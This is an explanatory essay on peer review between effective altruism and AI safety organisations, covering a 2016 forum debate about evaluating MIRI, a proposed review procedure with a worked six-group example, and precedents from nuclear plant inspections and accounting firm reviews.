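# Organisational peer review among effective altruism and AI safety groups: design, purpose and likely value

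## What is organisational peer review, and who proposed it?

In organisational peer review, people from similar organisations assess an organisation's efficacy, meaning how far it achieves its aims with the money and staff it uses. They look at its priorities, output, staff and management, and suggest improvements. The arrangement is often reciprocal, with one group reviewing another this year and being reviewed by it the next. The suggestion that charities and research groups in the effective altruism movement should do this for one another dates from a February 2016 comment on an internet forum, in a discussion of a group that worked on the safety of artificial intelligence.

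### The groups and their funders

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Much of its early work concerned global health charities. Some members came to think that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction, and that very few people were working to prevent it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was already working on the problem. It was founded in 2000 and took its present name in 2013. In the mid-2010s it mostly did mathematical research on how a highly capable AI system should reason and make decisions. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, was another early group. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk,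 the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and several others were founded in the 2010s, and key funders included Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025, became a major supporter of MIRI. It recommended a first grant of $500,000 in 2016, then $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, about $2.1 million in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020. The other large sums come from a few donors. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $5.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, $3.4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $1.6 million from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

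Smaller donors still matter, though. In MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, its first since 2019, individual supporters gave $1.8 million directly, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. Probably few of them had the time or training to check the work themselves.

### Why success is hard to see

A company that makes something nobody wants loses sales, and its share price falls. Outsiders can judge schools by exam results and hospitals by death rates, though these measures are crude. An AI safety group has no equivalent. It gives its results away, so they have no price, and the people it hopes to protect are not its customers. If it succeeds, a disaster doesn't happen. A donor would like to know the group's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group, but can observe only what happened.

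A further difficulty is that much of this work is hits-based research, in which funders expect most projects to fail and hope that a few large successes will justify funding them all. A good group might therefore go several years without a success, just as a poor one would.

Some organisations in the movement do have a number to guide their decisions. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, could compare the money it raised for charities with the money it spent. But when the Centre for Effective Altruism, by then its parent body, raised funds in 2016, the Centre gave up trying to fit all its activities into one such ratio.

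People disagree about how much feedback longtermist projects, which aim to improve the long-term future chiefly by preventing catastrophes, can get on their work. Eevee (2023) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* CEvans replied that such work has no concrete feedback loops. Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of pandemics, thought this much too strong, because Kaufman's project can test whether it recognises known pathogens in genetic sequencing data and learn from the result. CEvans partly conceded, but noted that this test does not show how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known pathogen, or how much early warning would reduce the harm. Both seem to be right, because a group can often find out whether it is getting better at a task, but the task's value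 remains a matter of judgement. The group therefore has to decide whose judgement to ask for.

### The 2016 thread

Robert Wiblin (2016), in *Let's conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI's implementation*, told readers of the same forum that giving to MIRI was "partly an act of faith" for anyone without the necessary technical expertise. Wiblin felt able to conclude that AI risk was an important cause and that the people at MIRI were broadly competent and trustworthy, but could not assess the quality of MIRI's past research or say whether its priorities were sensible or clearly worse than some alternative. Wiblin had heard opinions from a few better-informed acquaintances but wanted something more systematic.

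The post proposed surveying 10 to 20 people unusually well placed to judge whether MIRI was a good investment of skills and money, and whether it should change its approach to do better. They would include MIRI's own staff, people at related organisations and largely unconnected researchers. Wiblin compared the situation to that of science funding boards, which often cannot judge the work they pay for and so rely on chosen experts. MIRI seemed the most pressing case because it was so hard to assess and was asking for more money, so an answer would affect a real decision. Wiblin expected to find a well-run survey convincing whichever way it came out.

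Less than five hours later, another user replied, worried that the people who knew MIRI well enough to comment would tend to be those who already liked its ideas. The commenter listed other ways to gather opinion, such as asking computer scientists in general about AI risk, comparing MIRI's publications per dollar with those of academic departments, or paying an independent expert to get to know the organisation. The commenter also suggested that staff at MIRI and its peer organisations could give their impressions of MIRI's efficacy, called this "organisational peer review", and thought it could help MIRI improve. The reply added that reciprocal arrangements, in which effective altruist groups reviewed each other's performance, could be valuable in future.

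The whole proposal is three sentences long. It leaves open who would choose the reviewers, what they would see, and who would read the result. It differs from Wiblin's survey in two ways. The commenter had in mind a continuing exchange between organisations, whereas a survey collects individuals' views about one group on one occasion. The commenter's stated reason was to help the group under review, while Wiblin was writing for people deciding where to give.

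Other replies were less enthusiastic. One user doubted that a survey would add much to the public record of MIRI's several dozen conference papers, its regular collaborations, and the presence of Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on its advisory board. The same user observed that most citations of MIRI's papers came from MIRI itself or from people associated with it and its neighbours, which makes the public record weaker evidence than it looks. Another user wanted the forum to agree beforehand on what results would count as good or bad, because otherwise admirers and sceptics would both read the survey as confirming what they already believed. That user also compared the problem with distributing bed nets, where a charity can check the malaria figures, adjust its approach and check again. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, doubted that the survey would reveal much about its research, and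 mentioned that Open Philanthropy was already evaluating the technical agenda.

### How it differs from other kinds of review

Several people in the thread brought up more familiar checks, which are easy to confuse with a review of an organisation by its peers.

One user asked why MIRI should not simply publish in peer-reviewed journals, where an editor sends each manuscript to specialists who judge whether its argument and evidence are sound. Another explained that AI researchers mostly present their work at conferences, and that MIRI had a couple of dozen conference papers and a handful of journal articles. A third made the more important point that a group's publications do not show whether its strategy is right. A group can produce correct papers on questions that do not matter, or use twice the staff it needs to produce them.

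The shared name still causes confusion, because most later calls for "peer review" in the movement concern papers and ideas. *The case for building more and better epistemic institutions*, a list of ways to improve the community's thinking, includes peer review in that sense. Bouchard (2026) uses the term the same way in *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, and proposes that outside experts comment on research proposals as well as drafts, before a group spends months on an avoidable mistake. Such review might well improve the research, but it would not tell a director whether the group had the right people or the right plan.

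A financial audit is even less like organisational peer review. An auditor checks whether an organisation's accounts give a fair picture of the money it received and spent. Such records can settle disputes like one in the thread, where Wiblin had put MIRI's spending at around $2 million a year and a reader objected that its accounts for 2014 showed $948,000. The higher figure came from a fundraising page, which gave a planned budget of about $1.8 million. The reader pointed out that making a group look twice as big also makes it look half as efficient. But accurate accounts show only what a group spent, and assessing what it achieved with the money takes a reviewer who understands the work.

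The practice closest to organisational peer review is a funder's grant investigation, in which a grantmaker's staff study an applicant to decide whether to give it money and how much. These investigations can be very thorough. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work "especially difficult to evaluate" and arranged an extensive review of five of its best results before making the 2016 grant. A funder may also consult people who have dealt with the applicant, as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative did when it publicly asked for testimonials about three organisations. But the investigation is meant to inform the funder's decision, and the applicant knows that its income depends on the impression it makes and doesn't get to examine the funder in return. A grant investigation therefore counts as an outside review, as do reviews by hired assessors and independent critics.

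Lastly, charity evaluators compare many charities and tell donors which to support. GiveWell does this mainly for global health, and Animal Charity Evaluators does it for animal welfare. In reply to Eevee, a user named Jason said he thought evaluators work best where charities have a track record and do similar work each year, where the field changes slowly enough for reviews to stay valid, and where the best charities would otherwise be short of money. Jason thought these conditions applied much less to work on the long-term future.

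Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at a fund that makes grants in the area, was more hopeful and made some rough estimates in the same discussion. He used the "microdoom", a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that AI destroys humanity's prospects. If a campaign for a law on AI training has a 4% chance of success, and the law would lower that risk by one percentage point, the campaign is worth 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms. Using similar guesses, Larsen valued a year's work by an average newcomer to AI safety research at a little under two. He called both estimates terrible but better than nothing, and noted that a badly made law might do harm equivalent to five percentage points. On that guess, the campaign would score minus 2,000. A rating built this way can help people find where they disagree, but a donor who saw only the final number would learn very little.

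### Helping the group or informing donors

Wiblin's two questions, whether MIRI was a good investment and whether it should change, in practice need different reports. A director can use the advice that the head of operations is in the wrong job, but publishing it would be cruel to that person and of little help to donors. A donor wants to know whether a rival group would do more with the next $100,000, but the director can't use that information.

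The greater conflict is over secrecy. People speak more freely about a colleague's failings when the colleague's funders won't hear what they say, and a group will share its files more readily with reviewers who cannot publish them. Secrecy matters especially in a small field. Ozzie Gooen, a researcher who replied to Eevee, thought that people working on the long-term future were mostly on friendly terms and that candid evaluation was lacking. Reviewers also have a reason to avoid harsh public verdicts, since they can expect to receive one next.

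Donors, however, cannot use a report they never see. They also cannot safely rely on the reviews a group chooses to release, because the group has an incentive to release the favourable ones. During its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI directed readers to recent evaluations by four named people as "external endorsements" of MIRI as a place to give. This was not improper, and at least one of the four also had criticisms, but a fundraising appeal is unlikely to feature the least favourable opinion.

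Public reviews can be candid. When Open Philanthropy announced its 2016 grant to MIRI, it stated "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, on a page that MIRI's staff had seen before publication. But Open Philanthropy was the funder and had little to fear from giving offence. A neighbouring research group, which might want to hire from MIRI or apply to the same funders, is in a weaker position. So a reciprocal scheme probably has to put one purpose first, and the commenter's version, which emphasises helping the group improve, suits a private report better.

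No standing scheme of this kind seems to have followed, at least in public, though confidential reviews between two groups would leave little trace. Gooen's explanation for the field's lack of a charity evaluator may also apply here: the people able to do the work mostly preferred to make grants or do research, and no large funder had shown much interest in paying for it. Joel Becker, who had taken early steps towards an evaluator, also named funders' lack of interest as the obstacle. NunoSempere, another participant in that 2023 discussion, thought it had been a mistake not to invest more in such evaluation seven years earlier, the year of the thread about MIRI.

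## How would a mutual review between research groups be run?

The 2016 comment did not specify a procedure, but other proposals in the movement and practice elsewhere suggest a workable one. It would take a few months and need a convenor from outside the groups to choose the reviewers, manage the timetable and look after confidential material.

### Before the reviewers arrive

The groups first agree what the review is for and who will read it. Reviewers who don't know whether they are writing for a director or a donor will probably write a report that is too guarded to be useful to the director and too detailed for the donor. The people they interview also need to know, because a researcher who criticises the director in confidence and later finds the remark in a public report will not speak freely to the next panel.

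This is also the time to write down what would count as a good or bad result, as one user in the MIRI thread urged, so that admirers and critics cannot both claim the result proved them right. A group that promised a piece of software might agree that three outside teams should be using it by the end of the year. Setting criteria for hits-based research is harder, because most projects are expected to fail. For that kind of work, the groups could set a standard for conduct, such as stopping failing projects promptly.

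The reviewed group then writes a self-assessment covering its aims, how it used its money and staff, what went badly, and what it would cut if it had to. Reviews of university departments often start this way. Aaron Hurst suggested in *Social Sector Peer Evaluation*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that charities adapt the practice, with three to five leaders of similar organisations assessing each charity every three years. Without a self-assessment, reviewers spend their first days establishing basic facts and may judge the group against aims it never had. They also miss the chance to find out whether the group already knew about its problems.

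The most useful part of a self-assessment is a list of cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a reviewer's conclusion. Nate Soares gave a good example when replying to Wiblin on MIRI's behalf. He thought an evaluator should ask whether MIRI had chosen good research targets and was making progress towards them, and he named a five-year target, "naturalized AIXI". AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent that stands outside the world it reasons about. Naturalising it means describing an agent that is part of that world. Soares listed five problems, including how to learn about an environment from inside it, and counted a satisfactory algorithm for any of them as concrete progress. If MIRI made no such progress over the next four years, he said, he would lose confidence in the approach and eventually change course. Sceptics often predicted that MIRI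 could not get some of these results, so getting them would be evidence against their view.

Few groups commit themselves this clearly. But MIRI would still have decided what was "satisfactory", and Soares promised to spell that out later. A review panel would want to settle it before looking at any results. It would also want to add a crux about whether solving these problems would make real AI systems safer, since a group can hit a target that turns out not to matter.

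The convenor uses the draft cruxes to decide what expertise the panel needs. If a crux depends on a proof, at least one reviewer must be able to follow it. Another reviewer should have managed a group of similar size. The reviewers then declare their conflicts of interest in writing. Nearly everyone in a field this small will have some, so the convenor removes people with serious conflicts and lists the other conflicts for readers to take into account. If a reviewer doesn't declare a close friendship, its later discovery can discredit the whole report, including the parts that were right.

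Finally, the panel meets the group to agree on the cruxes, which are the questions whose answers could change someone's mind. The reviewers should propose some of their own, because a group is apt to leave out the question it would least like to answer. If the panel skips this meeting, it can easily write a long report on other questions.

### Deciding whom to ask

The panel reads the group's plans, budgets and research, and then interviews people. MIT GOV/LAB's *To improve learning, invite friendly criticism* describes peer assessments that worked in this order. Two colleagues read as many of each organisation's founding documents as they could before visiting, met staff from across the organisation, and discussed its strategy before asking how it carried the strategy out. Reading first saves the interviews for questions the documents don't answer, and the interviews are needed because documents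 alone show the group as its director would like it to look. The panel also interviews former staff, who have less to lose by being frank, and people who use the research, who can say whether it changed anything they did.

Wiblin's 2016 survey was a plan for this part of the work. Wiblin wanted to ask the 10 to 20 respondents, drawn from inside, near and outside MIRI and including former staff, about seven subjects:

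- the quality of MIRI's past work
- how well its staff suited their jobs
- its current strategy and priorities
- its operations and everything else it did apart from research
- how much difference more money or staff would make
- how its work compared in value with that of related organisations
- what it could do better

Respondents would receive links to MIRI's strategy and recent papers, and would comment only on what they knew about. Two or three people, ideally with different outlooks, would compile the answers so that nobody could tell who had written what, unless a respondent was happy to be named. MIRI and the public could suggest respondents. MIRI could also comment on the questions before they went out, and someone who understood surveys would check the wording. The person in charge would have a reputation for keeping confidences, would never have worked for MIRI, and would think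 AI risk important without favouring any one approach or organisation.

Readers disagreed most about that last requirement. One argued that an overseer who already thought AI risk important would tilt the survey in MIRI's favour, and wanted someone with no stake in the outcome. Others answered that someone who believes in the danger has a strong motive to get the answer right, while someone who thinks it negligible must also think MIRI useless, whatever the survey finds. One of them accepted that a neutral person would do, but said that few people were neutral and those few would hardly want the job. Wiblin's requirement seems reasonable for a survey of how well MIRI did its work, but it means that a donor could not have used the survey to judge whether the work needed doing.

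Readers also said that Wiblin should keep MIRI out of the survey altogether, and in particular should not let it suggest respondents. They also wanted the report to show the views of MIRI's staff and nominees separately from everyone else's. These requests partly conflict, because a survey without MIRI's nominees has no nominees' views to report. Separate reporting is probably the better remedy, because a group knows who has used its research and who has left, and refusing its suggestions would lose useful witnesses. The compilers should still choose the final list themselves, and get names of former staff from someone other than the director.

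However, reporting each category separately makes it harder to keep respondents anonymous. Fifteen respondents in three categories average only five per category, and if just two are former employees, MIRI's managers could guess who said what. Before respondents answer, the compilers could promise them not to report separately on any category with fewer than four people.

Wiblin wanted to encourage candour by stressing to respondents that open and thoughtful answers would help to solve the problem of AI risk. One reader also objected to this, thinking it would prime respondents to answer in a certain way. A promise of confidentiality would encourage candour without reminding them of the cause.

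### One referee for and one against

Reviewers who expect to meet the group's staff at the next conference have reason to soften what they write. One way round this is the platform Kulveit (2019) proposed in *Request for comments*, where volunteers would judge ideas for new effective altruist projects. After a quick check for dangerous information and hopeless ideas, one referee would write about an idea's costs and risks, and another about its benefits. The idea and both reviews would be posted anonymously on the Effective Altruism Forum for about a week, where the proposer could reply. A panel would then rate the idea and refer any disagreement to more senior people.

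Kulveit thought that a referee assigned to find faults does not seem unkind for finding them, and that it is easier to be biased in a defined way than to be unbiased. Kulveit acknowledged that assigning such roles is rare outside the courts, and that it might polarise people and feel unnatural.

Listing a project's good and bad consequences separately felt unnatural to Oliver Habryka, who had judged applications to a fund for work on the long-term future. He spent 15 minutes trying to list only the bad consequences of one project and failed, because most of them were bound up with the good ones. In Habryka's experience, people's verdicts on a project depended on a few uncertain facts, and it was useful to find out which ones. For example, if a research group doubles its staff in a year, an advocate would list the extra output and a critic would list the weaker supervision, but the important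 question is whether the managers still catch bad work.

Kulveit replied that the referees would talk to each other and consider both sides, but each would be responsible for making one side's case complete. The critic might start from a prompt such as "imagine this project fails" and work out how that could happen. This answers much of the objection, but it also makes the referees much less like opponents and more like co-authors dividing up a draft. Habryka was happy for reviewers to use both prompts but did not want to limit anyone to one.

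Habryka's other worry matters more for reviews of organisations. Habryka expected evaluators to misunderstand most proposals and spend hours criticising a plan that nobody had put forward, so that they would have no time left once the proposer explained. Kulveit saw nothing to stop referees asking questions earlier. Habryka replied that a team of busy volunteers would not do so unless the review plan made it easy. Groups could reduce this risk with little effort by meeting to discuss cruxes before anyone starts writing.

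Kulveit posted the proposal on 20 March 2019 and planned to try it on ten ideas about two weeks later. Critics urged a smaller test first, with one or two projects and a few friends. No results from either test seem to have appeared, so the design remains untested.

A little evidence suggests that a designated pessimist can be useful. *Predicting the value of small altruistic projects* (2020) reports an experiment in which ten forecasters predicted how many upvotes write-ups of various projects would get online. The organiser also made predictions as several invented characters, and the gloomiest, the "Bent Cynic", scored better than every other character and every participant. But the organiser published only five of the projects, and a reader suggested that the forecasters had simply overestimated how many upvotes an ordinary post gets. Upvotes are also a poor measure of a project's worth,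 as the organiser came to think.

Animal Charity Evaluators chose to have a member of staff, called the primary critic, check its own research. The critic follows each project throughout, looks for flaws, suggests fixes where possible, and makes sure that someone corrects the flaws. The organisation thought that giving the job to one person would make it clearer who should speak up about a serious fault. This arrangement is milder than having two opposed referees and probably suits a review panel better. One member would look for whatever the others had missed or excused, and the whole panel would agree the verdict. Without such a critic, each member of a friendly panel may wait for somebody else to raise an awkward point.

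### From the draft to the follow-up

Each finding should give the evidence, the panel's judgement, and what the group ought to do about it. The panel sends its draft to the group, which corrects errors of fact and writes a reply. If the panel skips this step, the group can use one wrong figure as an excuse to dismiss the rest of the report. The reply needs a deadline, as a reader of Wiblin's proposal pointed out, because a group that dislikes a report can otherwise delay it indefinitely.

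The group under review should not be able to rewrite the panel's judgements, and readers should be able to see what changed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this well when it reviewed part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. It published a review of the report as first received, and an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on the differences. METR recommended that readers consult the original. This was an outside review, but two neighbouring research groups could do the same, and they would have more reason to, since readers may suspect them of softening a draft as a favour.

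The groups should agree at the start whether the report will stay private, and keep to that agreement regardless of how favourable the draft is. The panel can also put findings about named people in a private letter to the director and publish those about strategy. If a published conclusion rests on confidential evidence, the panel should say so, as the reviewers tried to do in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), so that readers know which conclusions they must take on trust.

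A year later, the convenor or a member of the panel asks the group what it did about each recommendation. The group may have had good reasons to reject some. Without this check, a busy director can thank the panel and change nothing, and the reviewers never learn which of their recommendations were bad.

### An example with six groups

Suppose six research groups, A to F, agree to review one another privately to help each director run a better organisation. A panel of three reviews each group. The lead reviewer, who runs the review and writes the draft, comes from one of the other groups, and the second reviewer comes from another. The third comes from outside all six and might be an academic who works on similar problems.

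| Reviewed group | Lead reviewer | Second reviewer | Third reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | from F | from E | outsider |
| B | from A | from F | outsider |
| C | from B | from A | outsider |
| D | from C | from B | outsider |
| E | from D | from C | outsider |
| F | from E | from D | outsider |

The lead reviewers form a ring in which A leads on B, B leads on C, and so on until F leads on A. Each second reviewer comes from the group one place further back, so C's comes from A. No group sits on the panel of a group that reviews it, in either role, so it can't use a review to reward a kind report or retaliate for a harsh one. Groups could still pass favours all the way round the ring, which is one reason for having the outsider.

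The convenor may have to adjust the panels. If B nominates someone who left C last year after a quarrel, B has to send someone else. If B and C are competing for the same grant, B leaves the panel, the reviewer from A takes over as lead, and the convenor finds a second outsider.

Six groups soon run out of new pairings. If the ring were reversed in the next round, B would lead the review of A while still remembering A's report on it. Swapping the lead and second reviewers would be better. A would then lead on C, C on E, and E on A, while B, D and F formed a separate ring, and still no two groups would review each other. But E and F would review A in every round, and might get too used to it.

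The timetable might look like this:

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The directors agree the purpose, the readers and the standards |
| 3–5 | Each group writes a self-assessment of up to ten pages; the convenor chooses reviewers, who declare their conflicts |
| 6 | Each panel meets its group and settles three or four cruxes |
| 7–10 | The panels read documents, visit for two days, and each interview about a dozen people |
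| 11–12 | The panels write their drafts |
| 13–14 | The groups correct errors and reply |
| 15 | The directors and boards receive the final reports |
| 67 | The convenor checks what has changed |

All six panels hand in their drafts on the same day at the end of week 12, so no group sees what the other groups think of it until its own reviewers have finished writing.

Say that C builds software for testing whether AI models deceive their users. Its panel settles on two main cruxes: whether other researchers would manage just as well without C's software, and whether tests that work on today's models will work on more capable ones. Wiblin's seven subjects provide most of the interview questions, and the panel adds some that are harder to answer with a compliment:

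- For the director: what result in the next year would make you abandon your main project?
- For staff: which project should C have stopped sooner, and why did it carry on?
- For former staff: what did C's managers not want to hear?
- For users of the software: what did you do differently because of it, and what would you have used otherwise?

A bad panel might then write the following finding.

> C's software is high quality and the field values it. C could do more to engage with users and should think more strategically about its priorities.

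This feedback is too vague for anyone at C to dispute or act on. The panel gives no evidence for its praise, and its advice to engage more and think more strategically would apply to almost any organisation. A better panel would write something like this.

> C maintains four software tools. The panel wrote to the eleven teams that C listed as users, and seven replied. Two of the seven still use a tool, both the same one, and neither could have built it themselves. C's two engineers spend about a third of their time maintaining the other three. C should stop maintaining those three by March unless it can name a team that relies on them. The panel is only moderately confident, because four teams did not reply.

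C can check every figure here and knows what would change the panel's mind. Suppose C replies that one of the four silent teams relies on a second tool. The lead reviewer confirms this with the team, and the panel then recommends dropping two tools instead of three.

A year later, the convenor learns that C dropped one of the two tools but kept the other because a new team had started using it, which was a sensible reason to ignore the advice. The convenor also asks how the engineers used the time they saved, because dropping the tool helped only if they spent that time on something better.

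## How has peer review between organisations worked in other fields?

Nuclear power companies, accounting firms and donor governments have reviewed their peers for decades, and German research institutes go through a similar process. The nuclear scheme is probably the strongest. The accounting scheme offers the best evidence on whether peers judge accurately, because researchers could compare hundreds of reviews with what happened to the firms.

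### Nuclear power plants

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and hold them to a higher standard than the law required. They feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which takes its title from this predicament, presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

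Federal law also gives the companies a financial stake in one another's safety. If an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor.

INPO describes its own work in a chapter of *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, prepared for an international meeting. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. It has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, some on loan from the companies for 18 to 24 months. It expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

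A full review has traditionally taken a team of about 18 to 25 people. They examine operations, maintenance, engineering, training and emergency plans, and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. They also assess the plant's leadership and whether its staff put nuclear safety before everything else. Each plant gets some kind of visit about every two years, and each company's head office gets one every six. Between visits, INPO staff follow the plant's performance data so they can step in before a decline becomes serious.

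INPO scores each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and presents the findings to the company's chief executive. The team often shares its hunches too, so that the company can look into problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance. INPO and its members keep the reports from the public because INPO believes that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could use what they said. But the members have told INPO to give the reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer they own collectively, and the results affect each company's premiums.

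A plant that does badly gets closer monitoring, a recovery plan and help from other companies. If it struggles with a particular maintenance job, for instance, INPO can send someone from a plant that does that job especially well. If the company fails to respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board, and INPO can eventually suspend the company's membership. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, counted tough language, numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates among the reasons the system works.

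After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). INPO runs one of its four regional centres, and a full INPO review of an American plant now counts as a WANO review. The company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was a WANO member when a tsunami led to meltdowns there in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how well operators ran their plants. After the disaster, WANO extended its reviews to emergency preparedness and some aspects of design. Reviewers from the same industry can easily make the same assumptions as the operators about what needs checking.

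American plants have become much more reliable since 1979. INPO reports that the typical plant is now available to produce over 93% of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. It is less clear how much INPO contributed to this. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, also credits the companies' own safety culture, a strong regulator and a change in the regulator's approach. Since every operator is a member of INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members.

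The regulator's help has sometimes mattered. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO's president sent the company a scathing letter, and its two most senior executives left in 1988. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the NRC had closed the plant.

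INPO also has critics. Jack Devanney, who writes about the economics of nuclear power, calls it a bloated monopoly controlled by the big power companies, and argues that it has no reason to welcome new competitors or weigh the cost of its demands. Devanney says a plant's dues are about as much as its liability insurance premium. Such complaints are hard for outsiders to judge because INPO's reviews are confidential. According to GAO (1991), members of Congress asked the government's auditors in 1990 to examine how the NRC dealt with INPO, and pointed out that INPO's evaluations could be useful to the regulator. NRC staff can now watch some evaluations, but only if the plant's owner agrees.

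### Accounting firms

American companies that sell shares to the public must have an accounting firm audit their accounts. After several scandals in the 1970s, the profession's main body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up a voluntary scheme in 1977 in which firms reviewed one another's work, but too few firms joined. Small firms opposed making it compulsory, and the AICPA's members voted the idea down. They accepted it in a second vote in 1988, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, threatened to start its own inspections.

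From then on, every firm that audited a listed company had to have a review every three years. The firm could ask the AICPA to assemble a team, use an association of accounting firms, or choose another firm to review it. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003 and found that in 914 of them the reviewed firm had chosen another firm. The AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other, because it feared collusion, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had broken the rule. The user who suggested organisational peer review in 2016 had in mind two organisations reviewing each other, which the AICPA's rule would have prohibited.

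Reviewers interviewed staff and read the working papers from a sample of audits, but did not repeat the audits. They gave an opinion on the whole firm, which the AICPA published. A firm with no significant weaknesses got a clean opinion. If the reviewers found weaknesses that were significant but not serious, they listed them and still passed the firm. Serious weaknesses led to a "modified" opinion, and very serious ones to an "adverse" opinion. The firm then had to write to the AICPA explaining how it would fix the weaknesses.

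### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after overstating its profits. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, and Deloitte & Touche was reviewing Andersen at the time. Deloitte examined 240 of Andersen's audits and carried out extra checks because of Enron, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. It found "reasonable assurance" that the firm's controls met professional standards. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) adds that Deloitte criticised some of Andersen's documentation and its communication with clients' audit committees, but passed the firm overall. Andersen announced the result in January 2002 and had stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August.

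Deloitte may have described most of Andersen's work accurately. A sample of 240 audits could miss a few disastrous ones, and a firm can have good procedures that its staff ignore for an important client. The rules also barred reviewers from testing audits that were the subject of a lawsuit, which were among the most likely to have failed. But readers took the clean opinion as a judgement on the firm as a whole, although it gave no indication of the danger the firm was in.

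Other reviews of the largest firms also came under suspicion. CNN (2002), citing the Wall Street Journal, described a report which found that these reviews often contained what SEC staff considered major mistakes, which the final assessments often ignored. But large firms could also criticise each other harshly. The magazine CFO reported that PricewaterhouseCoopers found many violations of auditing standards at KPMG, and that a letter quoted in the press called these the worst results from a review of a large firm in 15 years.

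The scheme ended after the scandal. The Public Oversight Board (2002), which supervised it for the profession, voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself and closed in May. Shortly before closing, it conceded that people had come to see the reviews as "clubby". That summer Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose own inspectors now examine the auditors of listed companies. Peer review continues for the rest of the profession, and the AICPA requires firms in its programme to have a review every three years (*Peer Review Summary*, 2025).

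### Did the accountants judge one another accurately?

Clients would have had no reason to act on worthless reviews, so Hilary and Lennox counted how many listed clients each firm gained and lost in the year after its review opinion came out.

| Result of the review | Firms | Average net change in clients | Firms that gained clients overall | Firms that lost clients overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
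| No significant weaknesses | 453 | +3.5% | 60 | 29 |
| Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 71 | 70 |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% | 2 | 12 |

The percentages can make the effect look bigger than it was, because half the firms had no more than one listed client and about three-quarters had no net change. Still, 29% of the firms with serious weaknesses lost more clients than they gained, compared with 6% of those with clean opinions.

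Hilary and Lennox found two signs that clients left because of the opinions, and not because they already knew which firms were bad. First, firms that were about to get poor opinions had not lost more clients than other firms in the year before. Second, clients reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as poor internal monitoring, but showed no detectable reaction to visible ones.

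Surveys, however, suggest that many readers made little use of the reviews. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) examined 47 studies of the two systems and found that bankers gave the reviews little weight, and that nearly two-thirds of the company audit committees in one survey ignored them when recommending an auditor. These findings are compatible with those in the table, because a minority of attentive clients could produce changes that small.

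Clients can act on a review whether or not it is accurate, so a better test is whether the reviews agreed with other evidence of poor auditing. Hilary and Lennox found that auditors with clean opinions from their reviewers were less likely to have been involved in cases where the SEC took action over misleading accounts, but the SEC may have used those opinions to decide whom to investigate. *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* (Casterella, Jensen and Knechel, 2009) used an insurance company's files on 158 local and regional accounting firms. Firms with more weaknesses in their reviews were more likely to face a malpractice claim. A claim is only an allegation, and these were not giant firms like Andersen, but the result suggests that the reviewers were noticing real faults.

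They probably missed or excused many others. Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers gave harsher opinions to competitors (firms within 50 miles or, for national firms, other national firms). Hilary and Lennox thought it more likely that reviewers with nothing to gain were too lenient than that competitors were harsh out of spite, because no reviewed firm in the sample disputed its review in its letter to the AICPA. Firms that reviewed others also received better opinions themselves, perhaps because good firms get more invitations to review or because reviewers go easy on fellow reviewers.

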